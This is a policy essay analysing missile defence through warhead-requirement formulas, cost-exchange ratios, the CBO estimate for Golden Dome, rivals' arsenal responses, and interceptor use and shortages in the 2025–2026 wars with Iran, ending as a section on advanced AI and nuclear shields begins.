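Let *A* be the number of warheads that must arrive, *s* the share of the arsenal that would survive a first strike, and *L* the leakage, the share of attacking warheads that gets through the defence. The country then needs an arsenal of:

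*N* = *A* / (*s* × *L*)

The table applies this to a hypothetical country that wants 100 warheads to arrive.

| What its planners expect | Share surviving | Leakage | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50% | 100% | 200 |
| A defence that stops half | 50% | 50% | 400 |
| A defence that stops four fifths | 50% | 20% | 1,000 |
| No defence, but a more effective first strike | 25% | 100% | 400 |

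McNamara said that planners had to assume "a worst plausible case". Suppose they need 200 warheads to get through a defence that would stop one in five, so that 250 would be enough. If they fear that it would stop four in five, they will build 1,000, which is 750 more than they need.

In the formula, the defence stops a fixed share of any attack, but a real defence runs out of interceptors. If it can destroy at most *K* warheads, the country needs (*A* + *K*)/*s* warheads. The 44 American ground-based interceptors, even if every one hit, would raise the requirement in the example from 200 to 288. That increase is serious for a country with 200 warheads but trivial for one with thousands.

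The United States deployed MIRVs even though a country with weapons to spare should not need to react to an opponent's missile defence. It had more than 2,200 weapons on alert in 1967, so a Soviet defence would have had to stop 82 per cent of them to keep the number getting through below 400. McNamara had told President Kennedy in 1962 that the right approach was to take the requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it".

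Even if a rival reacts to missile defence, an arms race does not necessarily follow. Suppose one side deploys 100 interceptors and its rival adds a warhead for each. If the first side then adds one interceptor for every two new warheads, it adds 50, then 25, and so on, and each side stops after adding about 200 weapons. If it instead adds two interceptors for every new warhead, because any shot might miss, it adds 200, then 400, and the build-up never stops. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson analysed arms races in this way between the world wars. Whether the build-up stops depends largely on how much each step costs.

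### What it costs to cancel one more missile

The cost-exchange ratio is how much a defender must spend to offset each extra dollar the attacker spends. The defender can outlast the attacker if the ratio is below 1, and the attacker may eventually give up. If it is well above 1, the attacker can restore its position cheaply and has little reason to stop. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, made this part of a formal test in 1985. *Dome of Delusion* (Moric, 2025) summarises the test as requiring that a defence work, survive an attack on itself, and be cost-effective at the margin, meaning cheaper to extend than to defeat.

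The American Physical Society panel put the cost ratio of space-based interceptors to the missiles they stop at roughly 1,000 to 1. By its figures, stopping ten Hwasong-15s launched together, with 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, would take 5,500 interceptors costing $100 billion to $180 billion, or $10 billion to $18 billion per missile. North Korea could add an eleventh missile for about $20 million, a price the panel took from the American Minuteman III. The resulting ratio is between 500 and 900 to 1, which the panel rounded up. It thought the cost would remain highly unfavourable to the defence even if the estimate was wrong by a factor of ten. Against the faster-burning Hwasong-18, the ratio at the same prices is at least 1,600 to 1, even with no time to decide.

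These ratios apply to missiles launched together from one area. A missile launched from another continent would meet other interceptors already in orbit, so the defender would not have to buy more interceptors. But the attacker chooses where to put its new missiles and would put them next to the old ones.

Defences on land and at sea do better. Moric compared the costs of American interceptors and Russian or Chinese ICBMs, putting the ICBMs at $42 million each, including a silo and maintenance. One Next-Generation Interceptor, the planned replacement for those in Alaska and California, costs about $487 million, or as much as eleven ICBMs. A ship-based Aegis interceptor costs about $60 million, including its share of the launcher and radar. If each interceptor worked 90 per cent of the time and decoys never fooled the defence, the United States would have to spend about $8 for every dollar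 the attacker spent. If interceptors worked half the time and each warhead came with two decoys, that would rise to $70. Neither figure includes the cost of development or separate sensors.

A high cost ratio doesn't rule out a defence against a poor country. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, so the United States could spend far more per missile and still keep up. China's economy is close enough in size to America's that even a ratio of 8 to 1 would be hard to sustain. The ratio also leaves out the value of what the defence protects. A government might value a city at $18 billion or far more, and buy the interceptors even though its rival could cheaply offset them.

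### The $1.2 trillion estimate

In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress, produced the most detailed public estimate of Golden Dome's cost. *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) puts it at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon had not published a design, so CBO priced a hypothetical system that would do broadly what the president had ordered.

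Space-based interceptors account for $743 billion of the $1.2 trillion. CBO assumed 7,800 of them, enough to engage ten ICBMs launched at nearly the same time. According to the CBO extracts in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, each satellite would cost $22 million and last about five years before air drag pulled it down, so the United States would have to launch roughly 30,000 over the 20 years. Without the space-based interceptors, the total falls to $448 billion, but the system would no longer match the order.

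The $743 billion comes to about $74 billion for each of the ten missiles, nearly 1,800 times Moric's figure of $42 million per missile. The $74 billion is an average over the whole constellation, not the cost of stopping one additional missile.

The Pentagon puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. Spending at that rate for a second decade would bring the total to $370 billion, still less than CBO's estimate for a system without space-based interceptors. General Guetlein objects that outside analysts are "not estimating what I'm building". Defense One's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* reports his view that they take the cost of an old system and multiply it. His objection may be fair for the ground-based layers, but it is less convincing for the space-based one, because the United States has never fielded such a system and the size of the constellation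 depends mostly on orbits and burn times.

Tom Karako of CSIS raises a better objection, that CBO had to guess the number and types of interceptors the programme would need. He credited CBO with admitting that it did not know the final cost, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But the Pentagon is largely responsible for the guessing. A CBO director said on 19 August that the Pentagon had refused requests for briefings, according to the Arms Control Association.

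CBO's assumptions may even have been generous. Its report doesn't state how soon after a missile launch the interceptors would leave their satellites, but Stein, Lewis and Lair, in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, infer from the size of the constellation that CBO assumed about 15 seconds. That would leave practically no time for anyone to decide whether to fire.

CBO suggested that the two totals differed because the Pentagon was planning a smaller system, expected other budgets to cover part of it, or both. Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, says the administration "is not actually building what the executive order described". Guetlein has told Congress that he will not put boost-phase interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable, which fits Harrison's reading. Both estimates could be roughly right, but for different systems. If so, Russia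 and China have much less to fear from the system the Pentagon has budgeted for than from the one the president announced.

### Cheaper rockets and cheaper interceptors

Even free launches would leave most of these costs in place, though people who dispute such figures usually point to SpaceX's lower launch prices. The panel used estimates from 2012, in which launch made up about 40 per cent of the cost of a constellation, so free launches would lower its ratio from 500–900 to about 300–500. CBO already assumed a low launch price of $500 a kilogram, and found that launch made up less than 5 per cent of the cost of the space-based layer. Its satellites would still cost over $20 million each if launches were free.

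Cheaper hardware would make a much bigger difference. SpaceX planned to build and launch its early Starlink satellites for about $3 million a tonne, while the panel's estimate assumed $32 million to $54 million. At Starlink's price, the constellation to defend against ten Hwasong-15s would cost about $10 billion, and the ratio would fall to about 50 to 1.

Interceptors, however, are harder to build than internet satellites. In 2025 the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton proposed a constellation of 2,000 satellites weighing only 40 to 80 kilograms each. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, calculated that the kill vehicle alone would weigh about 30 kilograms before adding propellant and tanks. The kill vehicle needs thrusters powerful enough to follow a missile that is still accelerating, and a separate rocket to get it out of orbit in time. Wright concluded that satellites as light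 as Booz Allen's could not intercept such a missile.

The most favourable case for the defence comes from Stein and colleagues, who are critics of space-based interceptors. They assumed that each interceptor would cost only $1.3 million, a figure from a programme cancelled around 1990 that they consider unlikely today. At that price, a constellation able to fire twice at each of 34 heavy Russian Sarmat missiles would cost about $4 billion to set up, or $120 million per Sarmat. A Sarmat probably costs more than Moric's $42 million, so the defence would cost less than three times as much as the missiles, and perhaps about the same. But the interceptors could reach their targets as late as 100 seconds after the engines stopped, and by then a Sarmat could have released most of its warheads.

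| Defence | Main assumptions | Defender's cost per attacker's dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Space-based, against ten Hwasong-15s | American Physical Society prices, 30 seconds to decide | $500–900 |
| The same | Free launch | $300–500 |
| The same | Hardware and launch at Starlink's price | About $50 |
| Land- and sea-based | Interceptors 50% effective, two decoys per warhead | $70 |
| Land- and sea-based | Interceptors 90% effective, no trouble with decoys | $8 |
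| Space-based, against 34 Sarmats | $1.3 million interceptors, most warheads get through | Under $3 |

All these figures are for an attacker that only adds more of the same missiles. The attacker could instead build missiles that finish burning sooner. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that an ICBM with a burn time of 100 seconds would need to be only 5 per cent heavier than a normal one. If interceptors leave 30 seconds after the missile's launch, cutting its burn time from 190 seconds to 100 cuts the interceptors' flying time from 160 seconds to 70. Since the area each interceptor can cover is proportional to the square of its flying time, the defence needs about five times as many interceptors.

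The attacker could also shoot at the satellites. A 1990 study at the Livermore laboratory estimated that undefended interceptors in orbit would cost about 40 times as much as the small ground-launched weapons needed to destroy them. Russian and Chinese anti-satellite missiles probably cost far more than the study assumed. Still, a constellation that an enemy can shoot down cheaply fails Nitze's test of survival, whatever it costs to launch.

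### The Soviet answer to Reagan

Given these costs, a rival could afford to react, but that does not establish whether rivals do. The Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983 was the most ambitious defence any government had proposed, so it should have drawn the largest response.

Three senior Soviet scientists and analysts, Yevgeny Velikhov, Roald Sagdeev and Andrei Kokoshin, described a possible Soviet response to the American shield in a 1986 book. The Soviet Union would develop weapons to attack the shield directly, including ground-launched missiles, lasers and mines in orbit, rather than build a similar shield. It would also enlarge and vary its missile force, shorten the missiles' burn times and perhaps build cheap, unarmed missiles to draw the defence's fire. Former officials later said that such publications reflected official thinking, according to Stein and colleagues. China's diplomats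 and military specialists reportedly planned the same response, which they called the "Andropov solution" after the former Soviet leader.

Russia's Topol-M missile reportedly burned its fuel much faster than its predecessor, to make interception harder. The Russian researcher Pavel Podvig, working from official Soviet documents, concluded in 2017 that Reagan's missile defence plan had steered Soviet effort towards advanced missiles and anti-satellite weapons rather than discouraging missile development. Some of those programmes outlived the Soviet Union.

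The Soviet nuclear stockpile peaked in the mid-1980s, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on large cuts in 1987 and 1991 even though American research on the shield continued. Moscow may have been willing to cut partly because the shield remained a research programme. The Soviet case is therefore weak evidence of how a rival would react to a working system, but it does show that planners designed weapons against a defence that did not exist.

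### Russia since 2002

The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty led to a defence that could stop very few Russian warheads. Kristensen and Korda quote an American commander's count of 2,600 warheads for Russia's strategic forces in *World nuclear forces* (2026). If all 44 American interceptors hit, they would stop fewer than 2 per cent of those warheads. By McNamara's reasoning, Russia had almost no loss to offset, and its stockpile is much smaller today than it was in 2002.

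Even so, President Putin continued to develop the weapons he had unveiled in 2018 as ways to get past American defences. On 26 October 2025 he announced a successful test of the nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik, which Russia said had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. Three days later he announced a test of Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-armed torpedo. Facini and Stewart point out that space-based interceptors could not stop either weapon, since Burevestnik flies inside the atmosphere and Poseidon travels under water.

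Putin's speeches are poor evidence of his motives, because a leader who wanted the weapons for prestige would say the same thing. The slow pace of some programmes also suggests Russia felt no great urgency. Burevestnik had several catastrophic failures before the 2025 flight and is probably still years from service. Putin has said Sarmat could reach the United States over the South Pole and so avoid defences facing north, but it is more than eight years late.

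The design of Russia's new Yars-M missile suggests that missile defence can drive arms races. An interceptor can stop all the warheads on a multiple-warhead missile if it hits the bus, the stage that carries them, before it releases them. The Yars-M reportedly has no shared bus and gives each warhead its own small engine. The engines add weight, so the missile can carry less, a trade-off that makes most sense for a country expecting interceptors. Wright says Russia developed this design partly to complicate defences. Russia tested it on a Topol-M in 2017, when the United States had no space-based interceptors and no programme to deploy them. Russian engineers were apparently preparing for interceptors that the United States might build now that no treaty prevented it.

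### China's build-up

China's nuclear arsenal has grown faster than any other country's. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates it at about 620 warheads. In 2020 the Pentagon put it in the low 200s. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030, but has dropped an earlier projection of about 1,500 by 2035.

Both the current count and the forecast are uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's count only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new silos, some of which may not yet contain missiles. The forecast seems to extend the growth rate of 2019 to 2023 in a straight line, although the Pentagon reported slower production in 2024. China would also have to produce more plutonium or enriched uranium to go much beyond 1,000 warheads. American forecasts have been much too high before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected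 that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, a number China still hasn't reached. In *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, Schneider (2026) draws the opposite lesson from recent years and quotes an American general who said that China had "outpaced every previous estimate".

Golden Dome cannot have started China's build-up, because the Federation of American Scientists and other groups revealed three Chinese fields with room for up to 320 missile silos in 2021, four years before President Trump's order. Older American defences might have contributed, and the fixed-capacity formula gives a rough idea of how much. If China expected half its warheads to survive a first strike, it would need 88 more to make up for 44 perfect interceptors. If it expected only a fifth to survive, which is very pessimistic, it would need 220 more. China has added roughly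 400 warheads since 2020, so existing defences could account for about a fifth of the growth in the first case and about half in the second. Chinese planners may also have been anticipating bigger defences, which would raise both figures.

Kristensen and Korda think China appears to be loading the silos and developing an early-warning system to strengthen its second-strike capability. That aim is equally consistent with fear of American missile defences and fear of an American first strike. Beijing has said little to indicate which explanation is right. It has barely acknowledged the silos, and says it "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race", according to The Wire China.

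### Reactions to Golden Dome so far

By late 2026, rivals' statements about Golden Dome had changed much more than their arsenals. Beijing has said the programme will turn space into a war zone, and Moscow has called it "very destabilizing". In February 2026, North Korea's ruling party listed "special assets for attacking adversary satellites" among its military goals. Facini and Stewart mention reports that Golden Dome has inspired similar projects in China and North Korea.

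The missiles that have appeared since the order were begun too early to be responses to it. China paraded a new ICBM, the DF-61, in September 2025, and some analysts infer from its name that each of its warheads has its own engine, as on the Yars-M. If they are right, China must have started work on the missile long before 2025. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China's stockpile grew by about 20 warheads in the year after January 2025. That growth is slow by recent standards, but governments take years to turn a decision into warheads.

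CBO expected regional powers such as North Korea to build more missiles or better countermeasures against a system like the one it priced. It was less sure about Russia and China, which could already overwhelm such a system but might still enlarge their forces to make sure they always could.

### Other reasons to build missiles

In the table of warhead requirements, a defence that stops half of an attack raises the requirement from 200 warheads to 400, and so does a first strike that leaves half as many surviving warheads. An outsider who sees a country double its arsenal therefore can't tell whether it fears missile defence or a first strike. China has good reason to fear a first strike because accurate conventional missiles threaten its silos, and limits on missile defence alone would not reduce that fear.

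A government may also want more weapons for reasons that have little to do with survival. The National Security Archive (2021), introducing mid-Cold War documents, notes that neither superpower wanted to be inferior and that both sought an advantage. Swope and Dalton, writing for CSIS, similarly argue that today China wants dominance and Russia wants to overturn the existing order, so American restraint would not stop either of them. They accept that both may develop weapons to counter Golden Dome, but do not think this is a good reason to abandon it, just as the United States kept stealth aircraft even though rivals were learning to detect them.

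Domestic politics can also drive an arms build-up, even without an enemy. In his 1967 speech, for example, McNamara warned at length against the arms race, then announced that the United States would deploy a limited missile defence, giving China as the reason. Halperin, in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, first published in 1972, looks for the explanation in bureaucratic and domestic politics. McNamara also spoke of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry, meaning that once a weapon works, people in many places press the government to buy more of it than it needs.

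*Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X*, a U.S. Department of Defense draft memorandum to the president from December 1966, first cited the rapid growth of Soviet missiles and the new defence around Moscow as reasons to decide whether to produce and deploy the system. The American defence was thus partly a reaction to a Soviet one, as McNamara's theory would predict, and partly a product of domestic pressures.

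In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the idea of an arms race. He argued that American forecasts in the 1960s had usually underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that worst-case fears drove the competition. He also showed that American spending on strategic forces had fallen while Soviet forces grew. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary and a supporter of arms control, similarly observed that "when we slow down, the Soviets build up".

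Wohlstetter called the action-reaction theory a "portentous tautology". This is a fair criticism of a loose version of the theory, which can fit any result. A rival's buildup counts as a reaction, and a rival that builds nothing can be said to be waiting or reacting in some way that nobody has noticed. But his own evidence is limited, because spending can fall while weapons improve, and the United States was putting MIRVs on its missiles during the years he studied.

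### Telling a cause from a pretext

Timing can rule out some causes. For example, Golden Dome came too late to have caused China to build its silos. Timing is less useful for showing that a defence caused a build-up, because planners react to defences they expect as well as those that already exist.

If China fitted many of its missiles with features such as decoys, very short burn times or separate engines for each warhead, that would be better evidence of a reaction to American defences than a higher warhead count. These features add weight and expense, and their main use is against a defence. Silos and submarines, by contrast, help against a first strike whether or not the enemy has interceptors.

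Internal records are even better evidence of why a state changed its arsenal. In the 1970s British planners wanted their few Polaris submarines to be able to destroy Moscow, which the Soviet Union had surrounded with interceptors. Britain secretly spent about £1 billion on an upgrade called Chevaline, which replaced one of the three warheads on each missile with decoys and other equipment to get past the interceptors. British records document the target, the obstacle and the response, and nobody seriously doubts that the Soviet defence caused the programme. Because Chevaline reduced the number of warheads on each missile, counting warheads would not have revealed Britain's reaction.

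Comparable Russian and Chinese records are unlikely to become public soon, but the United States could learn something about both countries' motives by offering a deal. Facini and Stewart suggest that it propose limits on space-based interceptors in return for equal restraint on the Russian and Chinese weapons that worry it. If Russia kept Burevestnik and Poseidon despite a credible offer, its complaints about missile defence would look like a pretext. Acceptance would be harder to interpret, since Russia might be glad to trade away two expensive weapons that are not yet ready for use.

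## What defences did to the wars in which they were used

Nobody has ever fired an interceptor at a nuclear missile in war, so anyone judging nuclear missile defence has to work from arsenals, plans and speeches, which usually allow more than one reading. Defences against conventional missiles have been used in war. Iran fired well over a thousand ballistic missiles at Israel in the wars of 2025 and 2026, and these wars offer some evidence of how leaders behave when their country has missile defences and what they do when interceptors start to run out.

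The interception rates in these wars don't show how well defences would stop nuclear missiles. ICBMs are faster and can carry decoys. Even Obering, who supports Golden Dome, writes that the present American homeland system would struggle with Russian and Chinese countermeasures and multiple warheads. A miss would also do far more harm. Israel reported stopping 86 per cent of Iran's missiles in 2025, and Iranian strikes killed about 30 people, whereas a single nuclear warhead could destroy a city.

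### June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programmes on 13 June 2025, and the fighting lasted 12 days. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA, 2025), which promotes American military cooperation with Israel, counted 574 medium-range ballistic missiles fired at Israel. The Israeli Defence Ministry put the interception rate at 86 per cent, which FDD (2025), a Washington research institute, presents as a share of all the missiles launched.

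It can hardly be that, because JINSA (2025) said in a later press release that Israeli and American defences had intercepted 273 missiles that threatened populated areas, bases or infrastructure, and that 49 had hit. The interceptions were 85 per cent of the threatening missiles but less than half of the 574. The other 250 or so presumably broke down or fell on empty land.

The interception rate also depends on how many missiles malfunctioned. *The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, counts 59 to 64 impacts from about 550 missiles. If a quarter of the missiles malfunctioned, the defence stopped 84 to 86 per cent of the rest. If half did, as in April 2024, it stopped 77 to 79 per cent.

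Estimates of the interceptors used vary even more. *US used about a quarter of its high-end missile interceptors* (Mezzofiore, Qiblawi and Araújo) cites two people familiar with the operation, who said American forces fired more than 100 THAAD interceptors and possibly 150. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* estimates more than 150 THAADs and about 80 SM-3s, which the Navy fires from ships. JINSA estimated that only 14 per cent of the THAAD stock was used. An independent analysis on Arms Control Wonk gave minimums of 39 THAADs and 34 Arrow-3s, the Israeli interceptors that hit missiles above the atmosphere. Even 39 THAADs, which cost about $12.7 million each, is more than three times the 12 that the United States produced in fiscal 2025.

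### The 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the first phase of the war ended in a ceasefire after 39 days. The Israeli military counted about 650 ballistic missiles launched at Israel, according to The New Arab (2026). The Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv gave an interim figure of 570 that entered Israeli territory, according to Israel National News. Both figures could be right, since some missiles fail before they reach Israel.

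Breaking Defense cites a report that Israel's defences intercepted almost 90 per cent of the 650. Gulf governments reported even better results. Janes reports that the United Arab Emirates first said it had destroyed 132 of the 137 missiles launched at it on the opening day and that the other five had fallen into the sea. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* notes that the United States had not independently verified Emirati and Kuwaiti figures, but finds them consistent with the results Ukraine gets when it has enough interceptors.

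The hit rate rose during the war, which these averages don't show. The Jerusalem Post reports JINSA's finding that 3 per cent of the missiles fired at Israel in the first two weeks hit populated areas, compared with about 27 per cent between 13 and 22 March. Most of the increase came from cluster warheads, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. To stop them, Israel had to rely more on its Arrow-3s. It reportedly let some cluster missiles through to save interceptors, and JINSA believes Iran noticed and fired more cluster missiles. A bomblet does much less damage than a full-sized warhead, so the ninefold rise in the hit rate overstates the rise in destruction.

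The size of American missile stocks is secret, so CSIS estimates it from budget documents, subtracting missiles used in training, tests and earlier wars. To estimate how many were used in this war, it combined official statements with data from Gulf countries and past practice. The table compares its April estimates, as reported in *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026), with its July estimates of what remained, from Korte (2026).

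| Interceptor | Stock before the war (April estimate) | Fired before the ceasefire | Implied remainder | Left in late July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | 900–1,270 | 759–827 |
| THAAD | 360 | 190–290 | 70–170 | 234–278 |

The THAAD row shows more interceptors left in July than before, even though fighting had resumed, because CSIS had raised its estimate of the pre-war stock by 92 interceptors. The new estimate is 452, the figure in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). The increase is about as many interceptors as the manufacturer can currently make in a year.

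The Patriot figures are firmer. Internal Pentagon estimates put use at more than 1,200 missiles by late April, well inside CSIS's range. CSIS also estimated that the Navy fired 130 to 250 SM-3s and 190 to 370 SM-6s, according to figures reproduced on the website Uncrowned Armory. Some Gulf states may have come closer to running out. According to Fox News, JINSA estimates that Bahrain used up to 87 per cent of its Patriot missiles, the Emirates and Kuwait about 75 per cent, and Qatar about 40 per cent.

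### The case that shields restrain leaders

In June 2025, 49 hits killed at least 33 people, or roughly two for every three hits. At that rate, the 273 missiles the defences stopped would have killed about 180 more. This estimate is crude, because defenders try hardest to stop the missiles heading for the most crowded places. But it makes the lower end of Obering's claim about the 2026 war look reasonable. He said that "hundreds, if not thousands" more people would have died without missile defences.

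Missile defences are said to restrain escalation because a government that has lost 30 citizens in a fortnight will face much weaker demands for revenge than one that has lost 200. Bermant (2026) gives two examples in *Why Missile Defense Now Raises the Risk of War*, in *Foreign Policy*, before arguing the opposite. In 2012, when Hamas was firing rockets from Gaza, Iron Dome made an Israeli ground offensive unnecessary. In April 2024, Israel and its partners intercepted 99 per cent of about 320 Iranian missiles and drones, and President Biden reportedly told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu to "take the win".

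The 2024 case is fairly good evidence. Israel retaliated within a week, but with a small strike that both governments could play down. If a ballistic missile had killed a hundred people in Tel Aviv, the Israeli government would have found such a response very hard to justify at home. The 99 per cent figure overstates how well the defence performed, because it includes slow drones and cruise missiles as well as the ballistic missiles, many of which failed without being hit.

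Iron Dome's record in Gaza is more mixed. Israel sent troops into Gaza in January 2009, two years before Iron Dome entered service. It did not invade in 2012 but did in 2014, when the system was larger and its crews had more practice. A main aim in 2014 was to destroy tunnels, against which interceptors are useless. In 2021 Israel again fought without a ground invasion. In October 2023, Hamas killed about 1,200 people, mostly by sending gunmen across the border, and Israel invaded on a far larger scale than before. The pattern suggests that Iron Dome can remove one reason for invading, but does little to prevent an invasion when Israel has other reasons.

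Two studies test parts of this argument. In *Terrorism and Voting* (2014), Anna Getmansky and Thomas Zeitzoff compared voting in Israeli towns inside and outside the range of rockets from Gaza. That range grew between elections, bringing new towns under threat. Right-wing parties' share of the vote was 2 to 6 percentage points higher in towns within range, so the threat of rockets seems to move voters towards parties that usually favour a harder line. But the study did not measure the effect of missile defence, and people living under Iron Dome are still within range and still hear the sirens.

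Michael Armstrong's *The Effectiveness of Rocket Attacks and Defenses in Israel* (2018) compared casualties and damage in four conflicts, two before Iron Dome and two after. Armstrong estimated that interceptors had prevented only a handful of Israeli deaths in 2014. If that is right, Iron Dome may have restrained Israeli leaders by making the public feel safe, but it can't have done so mainly by preventing mass casualties from Gaza's rockets. Feelings of safety are harder to measure than casualties. A more direct test would compare opinion in similar towns with and without a battery nearby, for instance in 2011 and 2012, when Israel had only a few batteries and moved them around.

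### The case that shields encourage risks

Bermant argues that confidence in missile defence has begun to make attacking seem low-risk. In Bermant's account, Israel struck in June 2025 partly because it had already destroyed Iran's Russian-supplied air defences, and partly because it believed its own missile defences would limit civilian casualties from the inevitable retaliation to a manageable level. The article appeared on 9 February 2026, 19 days before the war began, as the United States was sending more Patriot and THAAD batteries to the Middle East. In it, Bermant warned that the Trump administration was under a dangerous illusion that its allies were now missile-proof.

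The timing is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. A government would also send the batteries first if it had already decided on war or if it feared an Iranian attack. Israel also wanted to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, which was a strong motive in 2025 regardless of interceptors. Bermant cites no minutes or memoirs showing how much missile defence influenced the decision.

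Better evidence came in July 2026, when the United States held back from a large attack on Iran. Fighting had resumed, and President Trump had said publicly that he was considering a "massive attack". According to Ynet's *Trump holds off major Iran escalation after Pentagon warns of interceptor shortage* (2026), he put the plan aside after meeting his advisers on 24 July. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had advised that a large campaign was feasible but could dangerously reduce the interceptors available in the Middle East. A heavier American attack would probably have brought heavier Iranian retaliation against American bases and Gulf allies. A week before the meeting, a ballistic missile had got through American defences in Jordan and killed three soldiers.

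If a shortage of interceptors helped to hold back an attack, a full stock would have made the attack easier to approve. The episode therefore supports Bermant's argument, though here the result was restraint. But it is only one case, and the advisers also worried about a wider regional war, the world economy, and energy and refugee crises. The account comes from unnamed officials, and Trump denied it, saying the United States had "far more than we need", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US officials claim munitions shortage wouldn't hinder renewed Iran strikes*. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026) also thought that the United States could still escalate to full-scale war.

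The temptation to attack may be greater when an ally supplies much of the missile defence, because the attack costs a government less if another country's taxpayers buy most of the best interceptors. In the 2026 war the United States fired more than 200 THAAD interceptors to defend Israel, about half its stock, along with more than 100 SM-3s and SM-6s, according to officials quoted in a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Israel fired fewer than 100 Arrows and about 90 of its shorter-range David's Sling interceptors. But the United States was also attacking in this war, so the figures aren't evidence that Israel drew it in.

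The two claims are compatible, and both start from the fact that a shield reduces the harm an enemy's missiles do. This eases the pressure to retaliate after an attack, but it also makes attacking more attractive to a government that is still deciding whether to do so, because it expects less harm in return. The April 2024 and June 2025 cases fit this distinction, and both involved the same country and much the same shield.

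### When the interceptors run out first

Suppose a defender has 600 interceptors and fires two at each incoming missile. Its enemy has 500 missiles and launches 50 a day. Even if the defence never misses, it will run out of interceptors after six days, and the enemy will still have 200 missiles. The defender can try to end the war within six days, let some missiles through, or destroy missiles and launchers on the ground, which saves two interceptors for every missile destroyed. The enemy can make the same calculation, so it has a reason to hold back its best missiles until the interceptors run out.

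In 2025 Israel concentrated on attacking Iran's missile launchers. Iran kept many missiles in underground bases, and its air defences were too weak to protect the vehicles that had to come out to fire them. According to FPRI (2025), an American research institute, Israeli aircraft hit the mobile launchers and the tunnel entrances, which trapped the remaining missiles inside and left the missile defences with fewer to intercept. These strikes therefore explain part of Israel's interception record.

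Launches also fell quickly in 2026. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in the first four days, but after a week the rates had fallen by 90 and 83 per cent respectively. CSIS credits this drop with making the interceptors last. The destruction of launchers may explain the drop, but Iran may also have been saving missiles. Its attacks on the Emirates held at about nine missiles a day from the third day of the war until at least 17 March, which fits either explanation.

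Attacking launchers to make up for a shortage of interceptors made sense for Israel because Iran had no nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear-armed enemy, the same attacks would look like the start of a first strike.

Rationing is the other way to make interceptors last. In July, Park warned in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that the United States and its partners might have to take more risks in choosing what to intercept, because nothing else in the region could properly replace Patriot and THAAD. In November, while Trump was considering resuming the war, *Munition Inventories* (Park 2026) still described a few munitions as critically short.

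A shortage in one region also weakens defences elsewhere. The Pentagon has moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, has warned that rivals may doubt America's ability to deter them. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates that Patriot and THAAD stocks will take three years or more to recover. In 2025, by contrast, JINSA suggested that firing so many interceptors for Israel showed strong support for an ally and might deter Russia and China. That argument is harder to make now that the United States has used about two-thirds of its Patriots.

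### Shooting down cheap drones

The Houthis, an armed group that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. American and allied warships shot down hundreds of Houthi drones with interceptors that each cost about a hundred times as much as a drone. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that the warships lost the exchange on cost, although they won every engagement.

They give no total cost, but other prices make the ratio believable. The American copy of Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone costs about $35,000. A Patriot interceptor costs more than $4 million, about 115 times as much. When a drone approaches, a captain will reasonably fire whatever is available to protect the ship and its crew, despite the cost. But the Houthis could afford to keep sending drones. In 2025 the United States turned to attacking them on land, and spent more than $1 billion on over 1,000 air strikes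 in Yemen before it stopped.

By 2026 American forces had partly adapted. CSIS found that they rarely fired Patriots or SM-6s at cheap drones, though Gulf states may have done so in the first days. The Americans instead used guns mounted on helicopters and other aircraft, and air-to-air missiles, some of which cost about $1 million each. At that price, using one missile against each of the 2,000 drones of the first four days would have cost $2 billion, while the drones cost about $70 million. Guided rockets and small interceptor drones are much cheaper, but the United States didn't have enough of them. *The Golden Dome Needs a Strategy* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington research institute, concludes that cheap attack drones can hold even the wealthiest nations hostage, and warns that the United States could soon face the same threat.

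## Whether far more capable AI could make a nuclear shield work

The interceptor shortages of 2025 and 2026 arose because interceptors cost millions of dollars each and factories make them slowly. Some people who study AI expect it to solve both problems, along with most of the others that have kept nuclear missile defence from working. Today neither the United States nor Russia can protect itself from the other's retaliation, a condition called mutual vulnerability. If AI does solve these problems, whichever country leads in AI could gain that protection.

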